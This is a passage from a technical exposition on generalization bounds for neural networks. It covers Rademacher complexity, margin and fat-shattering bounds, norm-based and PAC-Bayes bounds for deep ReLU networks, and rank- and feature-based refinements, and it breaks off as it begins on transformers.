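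2. The largest value of w·v for any w of length at most M is M|v|, which w reaches by pointing in the same direction as v.
3. The squared length |v|² is the sum of all |x_i|² plus the cross terms s_i s_j (x_i·x_j). Each product s_i s_j is +1 as often as −1, so the cross terms average to zero, and the average of |v|² is at most nR².
4. The average of |v| is at most the square root of the average of |v|², which is R√n. Dividing MR√n by n gives MR/√n.

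The bound does not depend on the number of features, and the true complexity hardly does either. If the n inputs are all at right angles to each other and have length R, |v| is R√n for every choice of signs, so the complexity is exactly MR/√n. If there is only one feature and it always equals R or −R, the complexity is still about 0.8MR/√n for large n.

Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, derived general risk bounds from this measure. To relate the measure to test error, one compares the training sample with a second, imaginary sample of the same size. Swapping the i-th examples of the two samples reverses the sign of the i-th difference in loss, and the swapped samples are as likely as the originals, so one can attach random signs to the differences. The largest excess of test error over training error in the class is therefore, on average, at most twice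 the Rademacher complexity of the losses.

By the contraction lemma, applying a function with Lipschitz constant 1 to every output cannot increase the Rademacher complexity. The logistic loss is such a function, so the Rademacher complexity of the losses is at most that of the outputs. For ERM with the logistic loss, the expected estimation error is therefore at most 2MR/√n.

Counting parameters gives a rate of √(d/n) for linear classifiers. Ignoring constants, the norm-based rate, MR/√n, is smaller when MR is below √d. For example, an email filter might have 100,000 features, each of which is 1 if a certain word occurs and 0 otherwise. An email with at most 100 different words has a feature vector of length at most 10, so if M = 2, then MR = 20. With 40,000 training emails, MR/√n is 0.1 and √(d/n) is 1.58. If the filter used only 100 words, √(d/n) would be 0.05, and counting parameters would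 give the smaller rate.

A norm-based bound can still depend on the number of features through the length of the inputs. If each of d features has variance 1, a typical input has length √d, and the norm-based rate becomes M√(d/n). This is below √(d/n) only if M is below 1. The email example avoids this dependence because nearly all of each email's features are zero.

### Margins and the fat-shattering dimension

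The logistic loss changes gradually with the output, but a classification error appears suddenly when the output changes sign. A limit on the size of a linear classifier's weights limits how clearly it can separate the classes but, as with ReLU networks, not how many labellings it can produce.

The margin measures this clarity. In general, it is the amount by which the output for the correct class exceeds the largest output for any other class. With labels of +1 and −1 and a single output f(x) whose sign gives the class, the margin is y f(x), where y is the label. An output of 0.8 has a margin of 0.8 if the label is +1 and −0.8 if the label is −1.

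The matching measure of capacity is the fat-shattering dimension at a scale g. It is the largest number of points that can each be given a level so that, for every choice of which points are "above" and which are "below", some function in the class is on the chosen side of every level by at least g. The pseudodimension is defined the same way, except that the function can be above or below the levels by any amount.

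The class of all functions on the interval from 0 to 1 with slope at most 10 has infinite VC dimension, because a function that stays close enough to zero can change sign between any two points. But for a function to be 0.1 above a given level at one point and 0.1 below it at the next, the points must be at least 0.02 apart. At most 51 points fit in the interval with that spacing, so the fat-shattering dimension at scale 0.1 is 51.

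For linear functions, the fat-shattering dimension is at most (MR/g)², and the Rademacher bound gives a short proof. Suppose m points have levels such that, for every assignment of signs, some function in the class is at least g above the level at each positive point and at least g below it at each negative point. That function's average score is at least g plus a term from the levels that averages to zero over random signs. The Rademacher complexity on these points is therefore at least g. It is also at most MR/√m, so m is at most (MR/g)². The dimension also never exceeds d, so the smaller of the two limits applies.

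Peter Bartlett's 1996 paper *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important* turns this dimension into a bound on the test error. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

test error ≤ share of training examples with margin below g + √( (2/n) [D ln(50en/D) log₂(1250n) + ln(4/δ)] )

where D is the fat-shattering dimension at scale g/16 and e is 2.718…. The logarithms and constants matter in practice. For D = 100, a million examples and δ = 0.05, √(D/n) is 0.01, but the square root in the theorem is 0.29.

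This bound can hold even when the VC dimension is infinite. An infinite VC dimension implies that for some distributions of the data, the number of training mistakes is a poor guide to the test error. Bartlett uses more information, namely how many training examples the function classifies correctly by a margin of at least g. If the data come from one of these distributions, few functions in the class achieve such margins on most examples. For the other functions, the first term of the bound is large, so the bound allows a large test error.

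### Two-layer networks with any number of hidden units

Bartlett applied the theorem to networks with d inputs and one hidden layer of sigmoid units. Let A be the largest permitted sum of the absolute values of the output weights. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the fat-shattering dimension at scale g is then at most of order

A²d/g²

The number of hidden units does not appear in the bound, and the hidden weights can have any size. The journal version, *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks* (Bartlett, 1998), contrasts this result with earlier theory, which suggested that the number of training examples should grow at least in proportion to the number of parameters.

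The proof uses a sampling argument that Andrew Barron attributes to Bernard Maurey. It shows that any network with a huge hidden layer is close to one with a much smaller hidden layer, as long as A is moderate.

1. Suppose the absolute output weights add up to A. Pick a hidden unit at random, with probability proportional to the absolute value of its output weight. Multiply its output by A, and reverse the sign if its weight is negative. On average, the result equals the output of the whole network.
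2. Repeat this k times and take the mean. A sigmoid's output is between 0 and 1, so a single draw has a variance of at most A² at any input, and the mean of k draws has a variance of at most A²/k.
3. Averaged over the training inputs, the expected squared error is therefore at most A²/k. At least one choice of k units does no worse than this average, so some network with k hidden units is within A/√k of the original in root mean square.

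A smaller network with k = A²/e² units is enough to come within e of the original. For A = 10 and e = 0.1, this is 10,000 units, even if the original network has a billion. Each unit has d weights, so describing the small network takes about kd = A²d/e² numbers. The hidden weights can be any size because a single sigmoid unit has a fat-shattering dimension of at most about d, however steep it is.

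In a network with W hidden units, capping the absolute value of each weight at B still allows A, the sum of the absolute values of the output weights, to be as large as WB. With a million hidden units and A = 10, the output weights must average 0.00001 in absolute value.

A small A also doesn't help unless the margins are large. Doubling the output weights doubles both A and every margin, so only the ratio A/g matters. Training on squared error often produces large margins because it pushes the outputs towards +1 and −1. Bartlett points out that if the average squared error on the training set is q, the share of training examples with margin below g is at most q/(1 − g)² for g below 1. With q = 0.01 and g = 0.5, this is at most 4%.

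The sampling argument needs many more draws in deeper networks. Suppose the absolute weights into every unit add up to at most A. To keep the output accurate to within g, the units one layer below must be accurate to about g/A, those below them to about g/A², and so on. The k-th layer from the output then needs A^(2k)/g² draws per unit. Multiplying these numbers over L layers gives a factor of A^(L(L+1))/g^(2L). The exponent of A is 6 for two layers, 30 for five and 110 for ten.

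Koltchinskii and Panchenko's *Empirical Margin Distributions and Bounding the Generalization Error of Combined Classifiers* (2002) replaced the factor A^(L(L+1)/2)/g^L in the bound on the test error with A^L/g, for activations with slope at most 1. The bound also contains the square root of the dimension. For ten layers with A = 2 and g = 1, the factor falls from about 4 × 10^16 to 1,024.

Their method uses the Rademacher complexity directly. It replaces the classification error with a ramp, which is 1 for margins of zero or less, falls in a straight line, and is 0 for margins of g or more. The ramp has slope 1/g, so the contraction lemma applies. For a margin g chosen in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ,

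test error ≤ share of training examples with margin below g + (4/g) × Rademacher complexity + √(ln(1/δ)/2n)

Any bound on the Rademacher complexity of a network's outputs therefore leads to a bound on its classification error.

### Removing one layer at a time

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, bounded the Rademacher complexity of deep ReLU networks by removing the layers one by one. Several norms work in their proof. With the Frobenius norm, let K be the product of the Frobenius norms of all L weight matrices. For networks without biases and inputs of length at most R, the complexity is at most

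2^(L−1) KR/√n

The bound does not depend on the width. To see why, we write the output as a·ReLU(Ch(x)), where a is the vector of output weights, C is the last hidden layer's weight matrix, and h(x) is that layer's input vector.

1. As in the linear proof, the best output weights point along the vector they multiply. The score is then |a| times the length of Σ s_i ReLU(Ch(x_i)).
2. Each unit of the hidden layer contributes one coordinate to this vector. A ReLU unit's output is proportional to the length of its row of weights, so the squared length of the vector is a sum over units of (row length)² × (match with the signs)². The Frobenius norm limits the sum of the squared row lengths. The largest total therefore comes from giving the whole allowance to the single unit that matches the signs best, and additional units do not help.
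3. What remains is the absolute value of Σ s_i ReLU(c·h(x_i)) for one row c. The sum inside may be positive or negative, and bounding the two cases separately gives two equal terms, hence a factor of 2. In each term, the contraction lemma removes the ReLU.
4. This leaves 2 × |a| × |c| × the length of Σ s_i h(x_i), which has the same form as in step 1 but one layer lower. Repeating the steps down to the inputs gives 2^(L−1) K times the length of Σ s_i x_i, which the linear proof bounds by R√n on average.

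The second step fails for some other norms. Suppose we limit only the Euclidean length of each unit's row of weights. In a network with at least three layers, we can replace a hidden unit with 100 identical copies and have the next layer average them with weights of 0.01. The function stays the same, but a row of 100 such weights has length 0.1. More copies make the product of the row lengths as small as we like, so limiting this product does not limit capacity. The Frobenius norm prevents this, because the 100 copies make the lower layer's norm up to 10 times larger.

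Neyshabur and colleagues also related K to weight decay, which penalises the sum S of all squared weights. For a given S, the product K is largest when all the layers have the same norm, so K is at most (S/L)^(L/2). Limiting S therefore limits K, but the limit can be exponential in the depth. For example, a network with ten layers and S = 40 can have K = 1,024.

### The step that reduces 2^L to √L

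The doubling at each layer is hard to avoid in this kind of proof. Neyshabur and colleagues give an example with three inputs in which taking weighted combinations and applying a ReLU raises the complexity by a twelfth, so an argument that removes one layer at a time has to increase the bound for each layer.

Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, keep the doubling but make it cost much less. Let Z be the highest total score in the class for a given set of signs. For any positive number λ,

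average of Z ≤ (1/λ) ln(average of e^(λZ))

They remove the layers inside the exponential. Each layer still contributes a factor of 2, but this factor now multiplies the average of e^(λZ). The logarithm turns the product of the factors, 2^L, into the sum L ln 2. The linear proof then deals with the inputs as before, and the result is

n × complexity ≤ (L ln 2)/λ + KR√n + λK²R²n/2

The term with L comes from the doublings. The middle term is the average from the linear proof, and the last term allows for the variation of |Σ s_i x_i| around its average. A large λ makes the doublings cheap but the variation expensive. The best compromise is λ = √(2L ln 2)/(KR√n), which gives

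complexity ≤ (1 + √(2L ln 2)) KR/√n

| Layers L | Factor 2^(L−1) | Factor 1 + √(2L ln 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 16 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 512 | 4.7 |
| 50 | 6 × 10^14 | 9.3 |

### What the norm product costs

Removing the factor 2^L does not remove all exponential dependence on depth, because K is itself a product of L norms. Suppose a network has ten layers, each with a Frobenius norm of 2, and inputs of length at most 1. Then K = 2^10 = 1,024. Leaving out constants, K√L/√n falls to 0.1 only when

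n = (1,024 × √10/0.1)² ≈ 1.05 billion

The same calculation with the factor 2^(L−1) in place of √L gives about 27 trillion examples. A margin of 1 requires about 37 billion examples when the calculation uses the actual constants from Golowich and colleagues' theorem and the margin bound.

The result is very sensitive to the norm of each layer. If every layer has norm 1, the calculation without constants gives 1,000 examples, and if every layer has norm 3, it gives 3.5 trillion. A Frobenius norm of 2 is small for a wide layer. A layer that passes on 100 numbers unchanged has a norm of 10, and the calculation gives 10^23 examples for ten such layers. Golowich and colleagues call the assumption of a bounded norm product quite restrictive in practice.

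If we know only the norms, the factor K is unavoidable. A chain with one unit per hidden layer can compute K max(u·x, 0), where u has length 1. When the inputs are at right angles to each other, these functions alone have a complexity of about 0.7KR/√n.

The factor √L is a different matter, since the chain computes the same functions at any depth. Golowich and colleagues therefore also prove a bound without L. Let G be a lower limit on the product of the spectral norms, which excludes networks that are nearly zero everywhere. Up to logarithmic factors in n, the complexity is then at most of order

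KR √(ln(K/G)) / n^(1/4)

where the logarithm counts as at least 1. The proof shows that if K/G is moderate and the network is deep, at least one of its early layers must be close to a matrix of rank 1, which passes on only a single number. The network is then almost a shallow network followed by a function of one variable, and such functions add little complexity. The price is a slower rate in n. Ignoring logarithms, this bound is smaller than the one with √L only when L exceeds √n, which is 1,000 layers for a million examples.

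The proofs that remove whole layers also rely on the activation acting on each unit separately. Magen and Shamir (2023), in *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks*, studied a single matrix of Frobenius norm M that feeds into an arbitrary function with Lipschitz constant 1, which need not act on each unit separately. For inputs of length at most 1, the number of examples needed for an error of ε can still be bounded independently of the matrix's dimensions. But in the worst case this number is exponential in M²/ε², up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, whereas for a single weight vector of norm M it is of order M²/ε². If M = 1 and ε = 0.1, and we ignore constants and logarithmic factors, the matrix needs about 10^43 examples and the vector needs 100.

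All these theorems assume a limit on the norms, but engineers usually train without one. Golowich and colleagues note that this is easy to fix by applying the theorem to K ≤ 1, K ≤ 2, K ≤ 4 and so on at the same time. This gives a slightly weaker guarantee, but one that holds for any trained network in terms of its own K. A network trained on true labels can therefore have a different guarantee from one trained on random labels.

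### Why the bound grows with K but only with the logarithm of B

Ou and Bölcskei's covering bound, whose proof rounds every weight, depends on the weight magnitude B only through its logarithm, while the norm-based bounds grow in proportion to K. They differ because the two proofs use different descriptions of a function, and larger weights lengthen those descriptions by different amounts.

Suppose a linear function has d = 1,000,000 features, each between −1 and 1, and the absolute values of its weights add up to at most A. We want to describe any such function to within a distance e.

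- Rounding stores every weight to the nearest multiple of 2e/d, so the errors add up to at most e. This takes about log₂(Ad/e) bits per weight.
- Sampling uses Maurey's argument with the features in place of the hidden units. It takes A²/e² draws, and each draw records one feature and a sign, which takes about 21 bits. The result is within e in root mean square at the training inputs.

| A/e | Bits with rounding | Bits with sampling |
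|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23 million | 2,100 |
| 100 | 27 million | 210,000 |
| 1,000 | 30 million | 21 million |
| 10,000 | 33 million | 2.1 billion |

Rounding needs 3.3 more bits per weight when the weights are ten times larger, because each has one more decimal digit. Sampling needs 100 times as many draws, because the error of the mean is proportional to the size of the weights, A, and falls only with the square root of the number of draws. A bound on the estimation error that takes the square root of the description length therefore grows in proportion to A with sampling, but hardly grows with rounding. However, the length of the sampled description hardly depends on the number of features, d, and it is the shorter of the two until A/e is slightly above √d, where e is the allowed error.

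The contrast is larger in a deep network. Doubling every weight in a ten-layer ReLU network without biases multiplies K by 1,024, so it takes about a million times as many examples to keep the norm-based bound on the complexity of the outputs the same. Rounding needs only ten more bits per weight. For classification, however, every margin also grows by a factor of 1,024, so the ratio K/g stays the same.

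For classifiers, the natural comparison is with the VC bound of order pL log p. Ignoring constants, and with a margin of 1 and inputs of length at most 1, K√L is smaller than √(pL log p) when K is below √(p log p). For the earlier ReLU network with 11 million parameters and 18 layers, this limit is about 16,000, which corresponds to a Frobenius norm of 1.7 in every layer. To bring K√L/√n below 1 with the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, K must be below 53, which corresponds to a Frobenius norm of about 1.25 if all layers have the same norm.

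## Which norm should be measured in a deep network?

Two ReLU networks can compute the same function with very different weights, because max(cz, 0) = c max(z, 0) for any positive c. If we multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by 1,000 and divide its outgoing weights by 1,000, the network's output stays the same for every input. The original and rescaled networks therefore have the same test error, so a measure of weight size that gives them very different values is an unreliable guide to test error.

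### Rescaling one unit

The smallest example is the network w₂ max(w₁x, 0) with both weights equal to 1. Rescaling its hidden unit by 1,000 gives w₁ = 1,000 and w₂ = 0.001 and leaves the output unchanged. With two hidden units, the network max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0) computes |x|. Rescaling only the first unit gives 0.001 max(1,000x, 0) + max(−x, 0), which still computes |x|.

The table compares four measures before and after rescaling. The path norm multiplies the absolute values of the weights along each route from an input to the output, then sums these products.

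| Measure | One unit: before | One unit: after | Two units: before | Two units: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest weight | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Sum of squared weights | 2 | 1,000,000 | 4 | 1,000,002 |
| Product of the layers' spectral norms | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1,000 |
| Path norm | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In the one-unit network, the factors of 1,000 and 1/1,000 apply to whole layers, so they cancel in the product of the layer norms. In the two-unit network, the second unit's weights keep the norm of the output layer above 1, so the product rises with the norm of the first layer. The path norm doesn't change in either network, because every path through a unit uses one incoming and one outgoing weight, so the factors cancel.

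Another remedy is to take the smallest value that a measure reaches under any rescaling. For the sum of squares in a two-layer network without biases, this minimum is twice the sum, over the hidden units, of the length of each unit's incoming weights times the length of its outgoing weights. For |x| the minimum is 4, so the original weights were already balanced.

As in two-layer networks, scaling up the last layer enlarges every margin without changing the predicted classes. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) therefore stresses that a margin bound must include the norms of the weights.

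Normalisation layers allow weights to be rescaled even more freely. Batch normalisation subtracts a unit's average over a batch of examples and divides by its standard deviation. If a unit outputs 2, 4 and 6 on three examples, the normalised values are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. With weights 1,000 times larger, the outputs are 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000, but the normalised values are the same. No other layer has to compensate, so the weights before a normalisation layer can have almost any size, and a path norm or layer product that ignores the normalisation is arbitrary too.

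An engineer can merge batch normalisation into the weights before measuring them, because the trained network normalises with a stored average and standard deviation, which is a fixed linear function. Layer normalisation, which is common in transformers, calculates a new average and standard deviation for every input, so no fixed set of merged weights exists.

### Spectral norms and margins

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, multiply only the layers' spectral norms, which are never larger than their Frobenius norms. Let s_i be the spectral norm of layer i and K the product of all the s_i. Let b_i be the sum, over the units in the layer, of the lengths of their incoming weight vectors. For inputs of length at most R and activations with slope at most 1, every network without biases satisfies the following bound with probability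 at least 1 − δ, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors:

test error ≤ share of training examples with margin below g + KRC/(g√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/n)

C = [Σ (b_i/s_i)^(2/3)]^(3/2)

The rows (3, 0) and (−4, 5) of a matrix have Euclidean norms 3 and 6.40, which sum to 9.40. The matrix's spectral norm is 6.71, so the ratio of the sum to the spectral norm is 1.40. In a layer of width W, this ratio lies between 1 and W.

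The exponents in C come from sharing out a permitted error among the layers:

1. A version of Maurey's sampling argument for whole matrices gives a covering of each layer. To come within e_i of the layer's outputs, the logarithm of the covering number has to be of order (size of the layer's inputs × b_i)²/e_i².
2. The earlier layers can enlarge the inputs by the product of their spectral norms, and the later layers can enlarge the error in the same way. If e_i now stands for the error after it reaches the output, the cost of layer i is of order (RK b_i/s_i)²/e_i².
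3. The errors e_i have to add up to the total permitted error e. The total cost is smallest when each e_i is proportional to (b_i/s_i)^(2/3), and it is then (RKC/e)².

C adds up a term for each layer and multiplies only the spectral norms, the factors by which the layers can stretch their inputs. In the earlier example of ten layers that pass on 100 numbers unchanged, the product of the spectral norms is 1, and C is 10^1.5 × 100, or about 3,200. The same calculation now gives about a billion examples, compared with about 10^23 when using the Frobenius norms.

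Bartlett and colleagues also allow b_i to measure the distance from a reference matrix fixed before training. With the identity matrix as the reference, C is zero in this example. They suggest the identity for residual networks, in which shortcuts carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged.

With zero as the reference, shifting a factor from one layer to another doesn't change the bound, but rescaling a single unit can, as the table shows. Like the product of Frobenius norms, K can still grow exponentially with depth. Even when K is 1, C can be as large as L^1.5 W. The required number of examples is then of order L³W², compared with L²W² from counting parameters.

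### How much noise the weights tolerate

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, reached a similar bound by a different route. PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") bounds the error of a randomly chosen network. Before seeing the data, we fix a prior distribution over the weights, such as independent Gaussians with mean zero and standard deviation σ. After training, we add Gaussian noise of the same size to the trained weights. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the second distribution is from the first, is then

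KL = (sum of squared weights)/(2σ²)

If the network tolerates a lot of noise in its weights, σ can be large, which makes the KL divergence small. The later digits of the weights then do not matter, so the network contains less information from the training data.

To get a bound for the trained network without noise, the proof uses its margins. Suppose that, with probability at least 1/2, the noise changes no output by as much as g/4 for any input. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample,

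test error ≤ share of training examples with margin at most g + 4√( [KL + ln(6n/δ)]/(n − 1) )

For example, suppose the squared weights sum to 100, with n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05. If the network tolerates σ = 1, KL is 50 and the last term is 14 percentage points. If it tolerates only σ = 0.1, KL is 5,000 and the bound is vacuous.

Neyshabur and colleagues calculate the permitted noise from the spectral norms. Adding a small matrix U_i to each layer changes the output by at most

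2.72 RK × Σ (spectral norm of U_i)/s_i

as long as the spectral norm of each U_i is at most s_i/L. Gaussian noise in a W-by-W matrix has a spectral norm of order σ√W, apart from a logarithmic factor. Choosing the largest σ that keeps the change below g/4 gives a bound on the gap of order

√( L²W ln(LW) × (RK/g)² × Σ (Frobenius norm of A_i)²/s_i² / n )

where A_i is the weight matrix of layer i. The ratio in the sum is the stable rank, which lies between 1 and the ordinary rank. It is 50/45, or about 1.1, for the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (−4, 5).

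Noise tolerance by itself depends on how we scale the weights. In the one-unit network, noise of 0.01 in the outgoing weight changes the output at x = 1 by 0.01 if both weights are 1, but by 10 if the incoming weight is 1,000. The proof therefore starts by rescaling the layers to have the same spectral norm, which changes neither the function nor the bound. This rescaling does not balance the units within a layer.

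Apart from constants and logarithms, this bound is never smaller than the published version of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky's bound, because b_i is at most √W times the Frobenius norm. It improves on parameter counting only if the stable rank is below about W/L, even in the favourable case where RK/g is close to 1. For ten layers of width 1,000, the stable rank must be below about 100. The bound's main advantage is its shorter, more flexible proof, which later work has adapted by changing the shape of the noise.

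### Path norms

A path norm stays the same when we rescale either a single unit or a whole layer. It is also easy to compute for a ReLU network. We replace every weight and bias with its absolute value and set every input to 1. Every unit is then either active or at zero, so the output is the sum over all routes, with each bias counted as the start of a route.

In a fully connected network with one output, the path norm without biases is at most the product of the layers' largest row sums. For example, suppose the first layer's matrix has rows (3, 0) and (−4, 5), whose absolute values sum to 3 and 9, and the output weights are 1 and 0.1. The path norm is 1 × 3 + 0.1 × 9 = 3.9, while the product of the largest row sums is 9 × 1.1 = 9.9. The product is larger because it multiplies the largest row sum by the total output weight of 1.1, although the unit with that row sum has an output weight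 of only 0.1.

Until recently, path-norm bounds did not cover many components of modern networks. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) extended them to any ReLU network without loops, including those with biases, skip connections and max pooling (which passes on only the largest of several values). The new bounds match or improve on the sharpest earlier ones of this type and apply to standard residual networks for ImageNet.

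Path norms don't account for the signs of weights, so they can be large even when paths cancel. For example, the earlier network 1,000 max(x, 0) − 1,000 max(x, 0) has a path norm of 2,000, although its output is always zero. Such cancellation is common in wide layers. A 100-by-100 matrix whose entries are 0.1 or −0.1 at random has a spectral norm of about 2, but each of its rows has an absolute sum of 10. Nine such layers multiply the path norm by a billion, but the product of spectral norms by only about 500.

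### Distance from the starting weights

Training normally starts from random weights, which contribute to every norm considered so far. If each hidden unit starts with an incoming weight vector of length 1, the Frobenius norm of the hidden layer before training is 8 with 64 units and 181 with 32,768 units. Measuring how far the weights have moved from their initial values excludes this contribution.

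Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*, did this for each hidden unit of a two-layer ReLU network. They define two quantities for unit j:

- The unit capacity β_j is the distance that its incoming weight vector has moved from its starting value.
- The unit impact α_j is the length of its outgoing weight vector.

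For a network with c outputs and fixed limits on α_j and β_j, the gap between training and test error is at most of order

(√c/(g√n)) × Σ α_j (Rβ_j + t_j)

where t_j is the root-mean-square size of the number entering unit j at the start of training. The t_j terms are the cost of training only the output layer on the random units, and the β_j terms are the cost of changing the units themselves.

This sum can fall as the network gets wider. If α_j and β_j both shrink like 1/√W, each product shrinks like 1/W and the sum of W products stays constant. In the trained networks that Neyshabur and colleagues examined, both quantities shrank faster than 1/√W, so the sum fell.

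Earlier proofs treated each layer as a unit, which can make their bounds loose. Suppose 10,000 hidden units each move by 0.01. The Frobenius norm of the change is 1, but the sum of the distances, which Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky use in b_i, is 100.

Rescaling a unit's trained weights changes the product α_jβ_j unless we rescale its starting weights too, so the product describes the training run and not just the final function. The theorem also applies only to two-layer networks. Making it hold for all limits on α_j and β_j at once adds a term of order √(W/n), which is 0.81 for 32,768 units and 50,000 examples. A variant of the theorem removes this term for very wide networks but has a larger main term. The bounds are still far too large to guarantee anything.

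### Where control of a norm is not enough

The factor C in the spectral-norm bound can grow with the width. A better proof could not always remove this growth, because limits on the spectral norms alone do not limit capacity independently of the width. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2022), in *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, proved this for ReLU networks with a single output. Let the output weights have length at most a and let the hidden layer have spectral norm at most s. If the inputs have enough dimensions, there is a set of about

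W × (asR/g)²

points that such networks can label in every possible way with margin g, apart from a constant factor. For linear functions with the same limits, the number is only of order (asR/g)². Since this is a lower bound on the fat-shattering dimension, the number of examples needed in the worst case also grows with the width, whatever the learning method.

The extra factor W arises because the activation removes cancellation. A W-by-W matrix whose entries are randomly 1/√W or −1/√W has a spectral norm of about 2 when W is large. Replacing each entry with its absolute value raises the spectral norm to √W, which is 100 for a width of 10,000. Two ReLU units can compute an absolute value, so a network with small spectral norms can still produce large outputs on many inputs at once.

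Limiting the Frobenius norm of the hidden layer to F prevents this. Vardi and colleagues prove that about (aFR/g)² examples are then enough, whatever the width. Earlier proofs of this kind needed an activation like the ReLU, for which scaling the input scales the output. This one covers any activation that is zero at zero and has slope at most 1. The two results are consistent, because F² can be as large as Ws².

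Amit Daniely and Elad Granot found a related limit in 2019. According to Vardi and colleagues, the result shows that networks with d inputs, a width of at most d and bounded spectral norms can label about d² points, ignoring logarithmic factors, in every possible way with a constant margin. This is about the number of parameters in the network. But the inputs have lengths of up to √d, so the result does not separate the effect of width from that of larger inputs.

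Spectral norms are enough in two special cases:

- **Smooth activations.** The lower bound depends on the kink of the ReLU at zero. Near zero, a smooth activation is almost a straight line, so it removes little of the cancellation. Vardi and colleagues prove bounds independent of the width for polynomials, for some sigmoid-shaped functions and for suitably smoothed versions of the ReLU. For powers such as z², the result extends to deeper networks.
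- **Shared weights.** In some convolutional networks with one hidden layer, the units apply the same few weights to different patches of the input. This sharing rules out the arbitrary matrices that the lower bound requires.

Distance from the starting weights also has limits as a measure. For a single weight vector w, limiting its length is equivalent to limiting its distance from a fixed vector w₀, because the fixed part w₀·x adds the same amount to every function's score, and this amount averages to zero over random signs. Magen and Shamir show that this equivalence fails for matrices. When a matrix with limited Frobenius norm feeds into an arbitrary Lipschitz function, their guarantee requires exponentially many examples but doesn't depend on the matrix's dimensions. If the limit instead applies to the distance from a non-zero starting matrix, there may be no such guarantee, even if the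 starting matrix has a very small spectral norm.

The guarantee holds again for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation that acts on each unit separately, and the required number of examples is no longer exponential. Whether the activation must be smooth is an open question. Magen and Shamir also use their negative result to construct a problem that stochastic gradient descent can learn even though limiting the norm gives no bound that holds for all the functions in the class at once.

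### Using rank and features

Recent bounds are meant to avoid the norm product, or the width factors that accompany it, by using more information about the trained network. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) measures each layer by the sum of the p-th powers of its singular values, with p between 0 and 2. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (−4, 5) has singular values 6.71 and 2.24. For p = 2 the sum is 50, the squared Frobenius norm. For p = 1 it is 8.94, and as p approaches 0 it approaches 2, the rank.

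Their proof splits each matrix into two parts, one with the large singular values and one with the small ones. The first part has low rank, so counting its parameters gives a small bound, and the second has a small norm, so a norm-based covering needs few elements. For layers of rank r, setting p = 0 reduces the required number of examples from order L²W² to order L²Wr. For larger p, the required number grows in proportion to K^(2p/(p+2)) instead of K². If K = 1,024 and p = 0.5, this factor is 16 instead of about a million, though the factor for the width rises from W to W^1.2.

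The bound holds for all values of p at once, so we can choose the best p for each layer after training. Rescaling a unit does not change the rank of its layer, but it does change the measure for larger p. The bound usually works better with zero as the reference than with the starting weights, because subtracting a random matrix from one of low rank generally gives a matrix of full rank.

*Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (Yi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) changes the noise in the PAC-Bayes proof. Equal noise in every weight is wasteful, because most small changes to a layer's weights have almost no effect on the output at a given input. With ten outputs, only ten directions of change matter at that input. The version of the bound that uses this fact replaces the factor W ln(LW) with the number of outputs. For a network with ten outputs and L = 10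 layers of width W = 1,000, the factor falls from about 9,200 to 10.

This gain requires the noise to be harmless for every input, which is a strong condition because the ten directions generally differ from one input to another. Yi and colleagues state that a network without the assumed structure needs their worst-case bound. That bound has a factor of W², which is a million in the example, so for wide networks it is looser than the original bound.

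Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, replace norms with a property of the features, which are the outputs of each layer on the data. The effective dimension of a layer's features is the number of directions in which they vary noticeably. If W_i is the width of layer i and D_i is the effective dimension of the features that enter it, the gap is at most of order

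√( Σ (W_i + W_(i−1)) D_i / n )

Up to constants and logarithmic factors, this formula contains no product of norms. However, the theorem that holds without extra conditions uses the input distribution as well as the training sample. Calculating the bound from the training sample alone requires assuming that the important directions can be estimated accurately enough from that sample. Li and Xu describe verifying this condition as an open problem.

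We can compare the bounds on an artificial network with ten layers of width 1,000, ten outputs and an R/g of 1. Each weight matrix has 20 equal non-zero singular values and rows of equal length. The table shows the approximate number of examples below which each bound is vacuous, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Bound | All spectral norms 1 | All spectral norms 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Product of Frobenius norms | 10^14 | 10^20 |
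| Parameter count | 10^8 | 10^8 |
| Spectral norms and row lengths | 2 × 10^7 | 2 × 10^13 |
| PAC-Bayes with equal noise | 2 × 10^7 | 2 × 10^13 |
| Rank, from Ledent and colleagues | 2 × 10^6 | 2 × 10^6 |
| PAC-Bayes with ten directions, if its condition holds | 2 × 10^5 | 2 × 10^11 |
| Features, if their effective dimension is 20 | 2 × 10^5 | 2 × 10^5 |

The spectral-norm bounds are smaller than the parameter count only in the first column. Doubling each layer's norm makes them 200,000 times larger than the parameter count, although the network's rank and number of weights stay the same. Even the smallest numbers in the table are four times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set.

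### Transformers

Ledent and colleagues note that both norm-based and parameter-counting bounds now exist for transformers. Attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions, allows more ways to rescale the weights without changing the output than a ReLU layer does. It compares the vectors x and y at two positions by the score (Qx)·(Py), where Q and P are the query and key matrices. No activation comes between the two matrices, so the score depends on them only through the product QᵀP.

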